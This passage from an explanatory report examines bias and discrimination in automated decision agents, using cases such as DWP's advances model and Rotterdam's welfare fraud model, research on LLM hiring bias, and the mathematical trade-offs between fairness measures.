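# Bias and discrimination in autonomous decision agents: debiasing, disparate-impact monitoring and business rules

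## What decision agents do and what counts as discrimination

A decision agent is software that takes in a case about a person, such as a benefit claim, job application or loan request, and makes a decision or takes an action with little or no human review. Some of these decisions are final, such as a rejection, while others, such as a fraud flag or a place on a shortlist, determine what happens to the person next. Banks have used statistical models to screen for fraud for decades, and language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) have recently taken on some of the same work. All of these systems can treat groups unequally, for instance by race, sex, age or nationality, even if nobody designed them to.

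### Three forms of decision agent

The oldest form is the scoring model, a statistical model, usually trained on past cases, that gives each new case a score. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one on requests for advances, which are early payments for people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system from December 2025, the department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes how the software flags claimants who score above a threshold. A member of staff then decides whether to pay, without seeing the score or knowing that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases to guard against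 human bias.

The model automatically refers some claimants for a check that others don't face. The referral typically adds a day's wait when staff go on to approve the request. DWP says the model makes no automated decisions, because a person makes every decision to refuse. But a system that flags people on its own counts as a decision agent even if it cannot refuse them anything.

A language model can also make the decision itself. A program sends it a prompt containing the details of the case and a request for a verdict, then reads the reply. In the hiring task in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a candidate's profile and returns a yes or no on advancing the candidate, with a quality score from 0 to 100. For loans, it returns an approval or refusal and one of five interest-rate tiers. The model doesn't need to be given past cases because it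 relies on associations from its training text. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Next Wave Arrives* that a conventional fraud or credit model always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model samples its answer from a probability distribution. The same application submitted twice may therefore get different verdicts.

A language-model agent works towards a goal over several steps. It gathers information, calls tools (databases, web searches, other programs) and acts on the results. In loan underwriting, Quick and colleagues describe systems that help applicants complete their forms, organise the application data, call a predictive model for the main assessment and tell the applicant the result. Staff may make the final decision or only oversee the system. An agent can therefore include a scoring model, and anyone who checks the agent has to check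 that model too.

People use the word "agent" loosely. Some apply it to chatbots that advise but cannot act, and some research on agents studies only single decisions. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark does this. Its conditions add instructions to reason, stage a debate or request more information, but each is a single call to a model, and no tools run. Such results may not carry over to an agent that looks things up and acts.

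### Where organisations use them

Adoption in hiring is uneven. In December 2025 SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them. Some 39% had AI in their HR function, and recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that these employers used automated tools mostly before a candidate had met anyone, to score CVs and written answers, grade game-like tests and assess interview transcripts. AI-led interviews are also spreading, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a low score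 may lead to rejection before a recruiter can review the application.

The share of employers that let software reject applicants unread is uncertain. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. When Resume Genius, a company that serves American jobseekers, surveyed hiring managers, 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Neither figure deserves much weight, because both companies sell to the hiring market and they asked different questions.

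The ICO's evidence suggests that employers misdescribe how they use these tools. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In one case study, a tool scored candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review them all, but concentrated on the greens and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, so the tool was a decision agent for the red candidates even though it only aided the manager's judgement of the green ones. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, UK data protection law has allowed such decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right of challenge.

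Financial firms report heavier use. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of surveyed firms were using or piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. Some 52% had adopted agentic AI, though more than half of those were still running pilots. Agents seldom make the final decision about a customer. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 105 firms detailed questions about agents for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% had deployed agents, but 46% had agents that could execute actions within preset rules and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.

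The best-documented British case in benefits is the model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used since about 2022 to screen Universal Credit advances. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, described it as the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

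A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, an employer may not reject an applicant because she is a woman. The list differs by country. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) treats nationality as outside the list, although section 9 of the Act defines race to include it.

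A proxy is a permitted piece of data that is statistically associated with a protected attribute. In a city where ethnic groups live in different areas, a postcode is good evidence of ethnicity.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. A lender does this if its agent adds points to the risk score of every applicant over 60. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a group leads to a much worse outcome for that group. For example, a hiring filter that rejects anyone with a two-year employment gap rejects far more mothers than fathers. British and EU lawyers call this indirect discrimination. Whether it is unlawful depends on the country and the reasons for the rule.

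The advances model shows how a large disparity can arise without direct use of the attribute. In 2024–25 it flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination and was assured that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. If the assurance is right, other details of a claim must correlate with nationality closely enough to produce the gap. DWP has not published the model's inputs, so outsiders cannot tell which details these are.

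### Bias as error, discrimination as wrong

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A model that estimates a 6% risk of fraud for a group whose true rate is 3% is biased against that group. Discrimination is a difference in treatment that is judged to be wrong or to break the law. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A legislature can forbid a motor insurer to price by sex even if the insurer correctly predicts that young men crash more often. A model that overstates the risk of people who apply at weekends is biased, but no law protects weekend applicants.

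DWP's figures show a disparity by age that looks like model error and a disparity by nationality with no obvious error. The department compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then refuse the flagged requests. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused their flagged requests only 0.58 times as often, so the model seems to have flagged too many older claimants. For non-UK nationals, staff refused flagged requests at 0.97 times the UK rate, a difference small enough to be chance. The flags were about as reliable for them as for UK nationals, but an honest non-UK national still ran roughly twice the risk of a needless check, or more. DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern of discrimination", but decided to retrain the model to narrow both the age and nationality gaps.

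These comparisons miss any mistake that staff and the model share, because DWP counts a flag as correct when staff refuse the payment.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose a fraud detector screens 1,000 claims, 20 of which are fraudulent. It flags 40, and 10 of those are fraudulent. Every claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
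| Fraudulent | 10 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Honest | 30 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of claims that really are fraudulent, is 20/1,000, or 2%. The detector's performance comes down to a few other numbers:

- The flag rate is the share of all claims that the detector flags: 40/1,000 = 4%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags: 30/980 = 3.1%.
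- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claims that are honest: 30/40 = 75%.
- The detector misses 10 frauds, half of the total.

The 3.1% and the 75% describe the same 30 wrongly flagged people, as a share of honest claimants and as a share of all flags. A vendor could cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be correct. The figures differ so much because the base rate of fraud is low. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even a 3.1% error rate among honest claims produces more false flags than there are frauds.

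Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The detector is right about 960 claims in 1,000, or 96%, but a detector that flagged nobody would be right about 98%. A better measure is how much the detector improves on picking claims at random. A quarter of the claims it flags are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims, so it does 12.5 times better than chance. DWP says the advances model is 2.9 times better than a random sample.

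In live use, an organisation knows only part of the table. Investigators learn the truth about the 40 flagged claims, but they can't tell the 10 missed frauds from the 950 honest claims that went through. Estimating the number of missed frauds requires checking a random sample of unflagged claims, and DWP sends staff a sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. An employer has a harder problem, because it never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

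To look for unequal treatment, an analyst fills in the table separately for each group and compares the rates. Two groups can match on one rate and differ widely on another, so the result can depend on which rate the analyst chooses.

### What autonomy changes

Human officials discriminate too, and members of the public whom the ICO consulted accepted that automated decisions could be fairer and more consistent. But a decision agent fails differently from an official. The plainest difference is in numbers. A detector with the rates above, run on 1.4 million claims, would flag about 42,000 honest people. (DWP withholds the number of requests that its own model handles.)

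A scoring model repeats the same error on every similar case, so applying again does not help, whereas an applicant rejected by one caseworker may do better with another whose prejudices differ. But a fixed model is much easier to test and correct than a hundred caseworkers. Firms that believe they are deciding independently may also share a bias if they rely on the same underlying model. Garvey and colleagues found that 63% of financial firms run workflows built on outside companies' general-purpose models, and that 76% use OpenAI's.

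Decision agents act quickly, so harm can build up before anyone measures it. The advances model refers requests in real time, and DWP usually pays the unflagged ones the same day. The model's fairness analysis for April 2024 to March 2025 didn't come out until July 2025.

A caseworker who opens each file may notice that a suspicious-looking address is a women's refuge, or that the morning's refusals all went to people from one town. An agent's decisions get no such scrutiny unless someone builds a substitute, and many organisations have not. About two-thirds of the firms that Garvey and colleagues surveyed do not monitor their AI for bias. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer that did not track how often a human reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score, so it had no way of knowing whether the red scores were right. Language-model agents widen this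 gap in oversight because, as Quick and colleagues warn, testing each component alone may not reveal how the components behave together.

Whoever builds, buys or checks a decision agent therefore has to design safeguards that do some of what the caseworker did by reading. They first find where bias can enter, which determines what is worth measuring. They then choose a measure and test the agent against it before it decides any real case. The test results guide debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training, instructions, internal activity or thresholds to reduce unequal treatment. Restrictions on the data the agent may use, and fixed rules on what it may do, address some of the unequal treatment that remains. Once the agent is live, someone has to monitor its decisions, and the organisation must justify or correct any disparity found.

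## How bias gets into a decision agent

A scoring model learns from past cases, so the search for bias starts with those cases, especially their labels. A label is the recorded answer the model learns to predict, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Language models also pick up biases from the text and examples they are trained on. Agents can add more bias when they confer with one another or act for a user.

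### Labels from past enforcement

Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 benefit claimants, and 2% of each group commit fraud. Investigators check a random 5% of group A and a random 15% of group B. They find 10 cases of fraud among the 500 people they check in A and 30 among the 1,500 in B. If the model's developers label everyone else as honest, the fraud rate in the training data is 0.1% for A and 0.3% for B. The model learns that fraud is three times as common in B as in A, although the true rate is the same in both.

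An ordinary accuracy test won't catch this, because the test cases have the same false labels. In the records, 190 of A's 200 frauds and 170 of B's are labelled honest.

Training only on the investigated cases solves the problem here, since 10 in 500 and 30 in 1,500 are both 2%. But this works only because the investigators chose cases at random, and real investigators follow tip-offs and hunches. Suppose they check people in A only on strong evidence, and 40 of the 500 turn out to have committed fraud, while they still choose at random in B. A model trained on those cases would rate A four times as risky as B. The bias can therefore work against either group, and a builder who doesn't know how the investigators chose cases can't correct for it.

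The Dutch city of Rotterdam trained a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate, and used it between 2017 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, and found that the data covered only people the city had already investigated. The labels were also flawed because "fraud" included accidental breaches of the rules, so a claimant who misread a form counted the same as one who hid a job. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on forms, a model trained on such labels will learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud, even if those people cheat no more than anyone else.

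Labels based on reports from the public can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá, in which Akpinar and colleagues removed synthetic crime records to match each district's rate of victim reporting. Models trained on the remaining records predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the true crime rate. A benefits agency that relies on tip-offs faces the same problem, because its labels depend partly on whom neighbours report.

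### Protected attributes and proxies

Some agents receive the protected attribute as an input. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which came to light in the late 2010s, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of claiming the benefits fraudulently. It used a machine learning model to choose some of the parents it investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch data protection regulator criticised the model because its inputs included whether a recipient was a Dutch national. It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused, because the authority also selected parents in other ways. The authority abandoned the model after the scandal broke.

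*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) connects the affair to a fraud register that the tax authority kept from 2013 to 2020. The register held information on nationality, donations to mosques and "non-Western appearance". The paper puts the number of people wrongly accused of tax fraud at 26,000. The Dutch foreign ministry also used protected attributes, nationality and gender, in its risk model for visa applications from 2015 to 2022.

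A model given nationality as an input will use it whenever it helps predict the label. Skewed enforcement is enough to make nationality predictive, as in the example of groups A and B.

Deleting the group attribute from the data leaves its proxies in place. Suppose that 80% of group B and 10% of group A have taken a Dutch language course, and that within each group, taking the course is unrelated to fraud or to who gets investigated. The 9,000 course-takers then account for 25 recorded frauds, or 0.28%, and the other 11,000 people for 15, or 0.14%. A model trained without the group attribute will still rate course-takers as about twice as risky, and 8,000 of the 9,000 belong to B. Removing the course from the data helps only if no other input carries the same information.

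Rotterdam's model used protected attributes and proxies for them. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports judged that the language inputs were the strongest proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk based on their language "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of origin (and thus race)".

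The list of inputs did not show how each one affected the score, because the effect of one answer depended on the others. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a claimant, and each tree corrected the errors of the trees before it. To isolate gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from gender. They tested all the inputs this way and concluded that the model was harsher on women, parents, young people and people short of money, among others. They also built two profiles from interviews, a struggling mother and a migrant man. Both profiles scored even higher when the journalists made them young and gave them poor Dutch.

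The journalists had no figures on how often each group committed fraud, so they could not tell whether the higher scores were accurate. But the model was not very accurate for anyone. The city's own evaluation found it only 1.5 times as good as picking people at random, while DWP reports 2.9 times for its advances model.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the top 10% of scores, but the city confirmed that it had never run it. A later Lighthouse Reports investigation found that Amsterdam, by contrast, had spent years trying to build a welfare fraud model without bias. Accounts differ on why Rotterdam stopped using its model. The city told the journalists that internal assessments had uncovered bias that it could not remove. A news story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website instead attributes the decision to outside auditors,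 who found in 2021 that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. Comparing the model's inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which had long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion, requires no access to the trained model, and Van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have spotted the trouble this way before launch.

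### Feedback from the agent's own decisions

Once an agent is live, it shapes its own training data. A fraud model flags claimants, investigators check them, and the findings become labels for the next version. Investigators don't check the claimants the model passes over, so there are no findings about them to train on.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the consequences for software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. A patrol plays the same role there as a flag in fraud detection. Their model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the system's running estimate of where crime happens.

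Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the number of balls for each area, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The next ball added belongs to area A with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

An unbiased estimate would require $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, which depends only on crime. The extra $n$ terms represent the feedback, in which old records are counted again because they determine where the police look.

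If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, and more data never corrects it. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of balls for the second area tends towards 100%, so almost every patrol eventually goes there.

Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Based on those estimates, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

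Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If patrols spend 90% of their days in one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and in simulation the estimated shares of crime came out about right. However, the method relies on police discovering crimes, and residents reporting them, at rates that match true crime. They acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed. In benefits, a sample of low-risk requests like DWP's could supply labels that do not depend on which requests the model flags, if the sample is random.

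Semsar and colleagues got more mixed results in a later simulation that used real crime records. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, to compare PredPol, a commercial predictive policing model, with hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was densest. They tested eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Under PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. Under hot-spot policing, this happened in six settings when the method used a month of data and in three when it used a longer history.

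The racial effects were less consistent. Under PredPol, the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of patrols grew in only half the settings. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the model used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. PredPol was also fairer and more accurate on average than the simpler methods over the 300 days, although most of its gaps grew faster. So a feedback loop tends to concentrate attention, but which group is harmed depends on the data and the model. The simulation treated recorded crime as all crime, so it could not measure the harm from skewed records.

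There is little field evidence on feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2018 trial in which Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But the trial did not examine how patrols shift over long-term use, when a feedback loop would appear.

Hiring models can fall into a similar loop. A conventional model picks the candidates with the highest predicted success, so it has little data on groups that have had few interviews and may never get more. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared this approach with a model that gives candidates extra credit when its predictions about them are uncertain. Li told MIT Sloan that the conventional model would raise hiring rates but virtually eliminate Black and Hispanic candidates.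 The exploring model led to twice as many interviews for under-represented minorities and more than doubled the predicted hiring yield, even though it gave no credit for diversity. An employer that uses only the conventional model may therefore lose good candidates as well as treat groups unequally.

### Pretraining and post-training of language models

A language model can pick up bias in pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach the base model to follow instructions and give good answers, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

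Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated the effects of the two stages by testing ten open models, each from a different developer, in both base and post-trained form. They covered 76 occupations, mostly ones that require a bachelor's degree. For each occupation, they used data on real vacancies and careers to generate ten prompts, each with a vacancy and two candidates. They made eight versions of each prompt by varying one candidate's name to signal race and sex, and the graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45. Each model chose whom to interview 20 times per version, with the order of the candidates reversed half the time, for a total of 121,600 decisions for each form of each model.

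Base models called back older candidates 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones with the same qualifications. Post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points, to 5.7. The gap grew in eight of the ten models and shrank slightly in the other two. After post-training, it ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training had no such consistent effect on race or sex gaps. Most models slightly favored Black and female candidates, and the average changes in these gaps came largely from a few outliers.

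The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo model from each step of post-training, so the age penalty can be compared across steps. The penalty was 5.1 points in the base model and 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then 9.4 and 9.3 after the two later steps. Fine-tuning, which developers can also use to reduce bias, therefore seems to have roughly doubled the penalty. But it also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' qualifications to the job, so developers can't simply skip it. This evidence comes from one model family, and Bone and colleagues did not identify which training examples were responsible.

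### Many employers with similar models

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can try another. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) in which American employers called back Black applicants less often than White ones by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied greatly from firm to firm. Similar models can remove that variation, and with it the applicant's other options. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use one model that always gives the same verdict, half of all applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer still rejects the same share of applicants and is no more biased than before, so an audit of any one of them would not detect the change.

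Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the trials. Ten independent coin-flippers would exclude about 1% of applicants, while the base models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the post-trained models' exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. It averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

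Most of the overall rise came from post-trained models agreeing more about who is qualified, so the same weaker candidates are rejected everywhere. That isn't discrimination, but the differences between groups do reflect bias, because all eight versions of a candidate had the same qualifications.

The 17.3% is not an estimate for any real labour market. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group, while the base models excluded less than 1%. The exclusion rate evidently depends heavily on how the employer asks the models to assess candidates. All ten models also saw the same vacancy and prompt. Real employers differ in both, which should reduce agreement, but employers that buy the same screening product would probably agree more often than ten different models. The models were also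 small enough to run on a single chip, so the results may not carry over to the larger commercial models that many firms use.

### Several agents deciding together

Some developers have several language models discuss a case before reaching a verdict, because discussion can improve accuracy. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested how this discussion affects bias. They built 20 systems, each with three different models from a pool of ten that included some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight systems judged the credit risk of 763 customers of a German bank. The other twelve predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The prompts stated each person's sex.

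Madigan and colleagues used two forms of discussion among three agents. In one, every agent saw the others' answers and refined them over successive rounds. In the other, each agent first drafted an answer alone and then revised it after reading the other drafts. Discussion ended when all three agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, the last agent's answer stood.

A group's accuracy gap was hard to predict from its members' gaps. On the income task, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo working alone each had a gap in accuracy between men and women of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Together, their gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the form of discussion. But when GPT-4.1 worked with two other models whose gaps were 9.5 and 10.8 points, the group's gap fell to 9.2 or 7.7 points.

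Across all the systems, discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap a little but occasionally widened it a lot. The table shows how each gap changed relative to a member working alone.

| Gap between men and women | Task | Median change | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Income | −3% | +38% | +129% |
| Accuracy | Credit | −8% | +45% | +131% |
| False positive rate | Income | −12% | +221% | +656% |
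| False positive rate | Credit | −16% | +238% | +666% |
| False discovery rate | Income | +6% | +418% | +921% |
| False discovery rate | Credit | +10% | +170% | +414% |

The extreme figures are less reliable than they look. A gap that starts near zero can grow tenfold and still be small. With twelve systems, three members and two forms of discussion, the income task yields at most 72 comparisons, so the 99th percentile is roughly the single worst one. The samples were also small. In a set of 488 people, the less common sex has at most 244 members, and six changed verdicts among them would be enough to widen an accuracy gap from 10.9 to 13.3 points. The results don't establish how often discussion makes bias worse, but they are a good reason to test a group of agents as a whole, because finding no bias in each member doesn't guarantee that the group is unbiased.

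### Assumptions about the person an agent acts for

A personal assistant works for its user rather than for a bank or employer. It books appointments, buys things and writes messages, and it has to guess what the user would want. If it bases those guesses on the user's race or sex, it can serve some users worse than others without rejecting anyone.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such guesses in everyday life. They took 268 activities from an American survey of how people spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology. For each of the 804 pairs, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 characters from each group, with different names, backgrounds and personalities, and chose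 an option for each. After removing scenarios that hinted at the group, the researchers had 506 in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

Some patterns recurred across unrelated tasks. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose whatever gave more privacy. In almost half of the 506 scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, so the differences the model had written into the characters often did not affect their choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max ranked the groups' choices similarly in more than 90% of the 306 scenarios that Alexander and colleagues reran.

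The effects of small assumptions like these could accumulate across tasks. An agent that predicts a Native American user will prefer informal contact might phone a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to rely on in a later complaint or appeal.

The atlas does not show how common the problem is. Alexander and colleagues were looking for disparities, and they let the model rewrite a failed scenario up to three times. They also did not test deployed assistants, and playing a character from a named group probably invites more stereotyping than helping a real user does.

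Human reviewers may not be good at catching this kind of bias. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of scenarios and pick the one that deserved a review more. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Some dismissed a disparity as realistic because it matched their stereotypes. One participant accepted that women would set off an alarm when a stranger rang the doorbell, while another objected that the same scenario made women look fearful.

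### Evidence for each route

Comparing outcomes by group can show that a disparity exists, but finding its source takes more specific evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Labels from past enforcement | Investigation rates by group, the reasons for each investigation, and fraud rates in a random sample of all cases |
| Protected attribute as an input | The list of inputs, and a change in score when only the attribute changes |
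| Proxies | Success in predicting group membership from the permitted inputs, and a change in score when only the suspected proxy changes |
| Feedback | A growing concentration of flags on one group over successive versions, without a matching rise in random checks |
| Pretraining or post-training | Different gaps between groups when the base model, intermediate versions and final model judge the same candidates |
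| Similar models at many employers | The share of identical test applicants whom nearly all the employers' systems reject, by group |
| Several agents deciding together | A gap for the whole system that differs from its members' gaps on the same cases, and that persists over repeated runs |
| Assumptions about the user | Different choices on the same task when only the user's group changes, with the same tendency across many tasks |

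## Choosing a measure of unequal treatment

To compare how an agent treats two groups, an evaluator has to choose which rate to use. Amsterdam's attempt to build an unbiased welfare fraud model shows how much this choice matters. Lighthouse Reports calculated four rates for the first version of the model, which selected applications for investigation. In the formulas, TP, FP and TN are a group's true positives, false positives and true negatives, and N is the size of the group.

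| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | FP / N | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. An operator who picks a measure after testing could use this table to defend or condemn the model. Operators therefore have to choose the measure before the test, and that choice also sets the target for any correction.

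### Whom each measure serves

If groups are flagged at equal rates, no group as a whole gets more than its share of scrutiny or, in hiring, less than its share of interviews. The operator can check these rates without knowing who committed fraud. But even a perfect detector would fail this test if one group committed fraud at a higher rate than the other.

The false positive rate is an honest person's risk of being flagged. The false discovery rate matters more to people the agent has already flagged and to the investigator who must decide how seriously to take a flag.

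The share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged equals the group's flag rate multiplied by its false discovery rate. This measure suits a community that shares the burden of needless investigations, and Amsterdam chose it.

Calibration applies to the score itself, before any threshold. If $Y=1$ means fraud, $S$ is the score and $G$ the group, it requires for every score $s$ that

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=B)$$

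Calibration helps whoever acts on the score, because a given score then implies the same risk in both groups. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal false discovery rates, since one group's flagged members may score further above the threshold than the other's.

The counterfactual measure compares the decision on one case under two group signals, such as a man's name and a woman's:

$$d(x,A)=d(x,B)$$

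Here $d$ is the decision and $x$ is everything else in the case. This measure serves the individual applicant. Over many such pairs, the operator reports the difference between the two decision rates.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a share $p$ of a group commits fraud, and the agent catches a share TPR of those frauds (the true positive rate). In a group of $N$ people, that makes $N \times p \times \text{TPR}$ correct flags. Each correct flag comes with FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ honest people gives

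$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}\times\text{TPR}$$

A fraud-detection agent can have the same false discovery rate (75%) and true positive rate (50%) in two groups but different false positive rates. If 2% of group A and 4% of group B commit fraud, the agent flags 4% of A and 8% of B. Its false positive rate is 3.1% in A and 6.25% in B, so an honest member of B is about twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of A, even though the flags are equally reliable in both groups.

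*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equivalent formula to prove that this is unavoidable. If base rates differ between two groups but the false discovery rate is the same, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same share of missed frauds. The only exceptions are an agent that never flags an honest person and one that catches no fraud.

The operator has to give up one of the three equalities. In the example, the agent gives up equal false positive rates. It could lower B's false positive rate to 3.1% and keep flags equally reliable in both groups, but it would catch only 24% of B's frauds. If it equalised the false positive rate and the share of frauds caught, 75% of flags in A would be wrong, compared with 60% in B.

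Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had found that among defendants in one Florida county who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. The company behind the tool answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

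Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: the scores match the true risk within each group, people who will offend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason is short. Let the two averages be $u$ for offenders and $v$ for everyone else. If the scores match true risk, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

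$$pu+(1-p)v=p,\quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)v=p(1-u)$$

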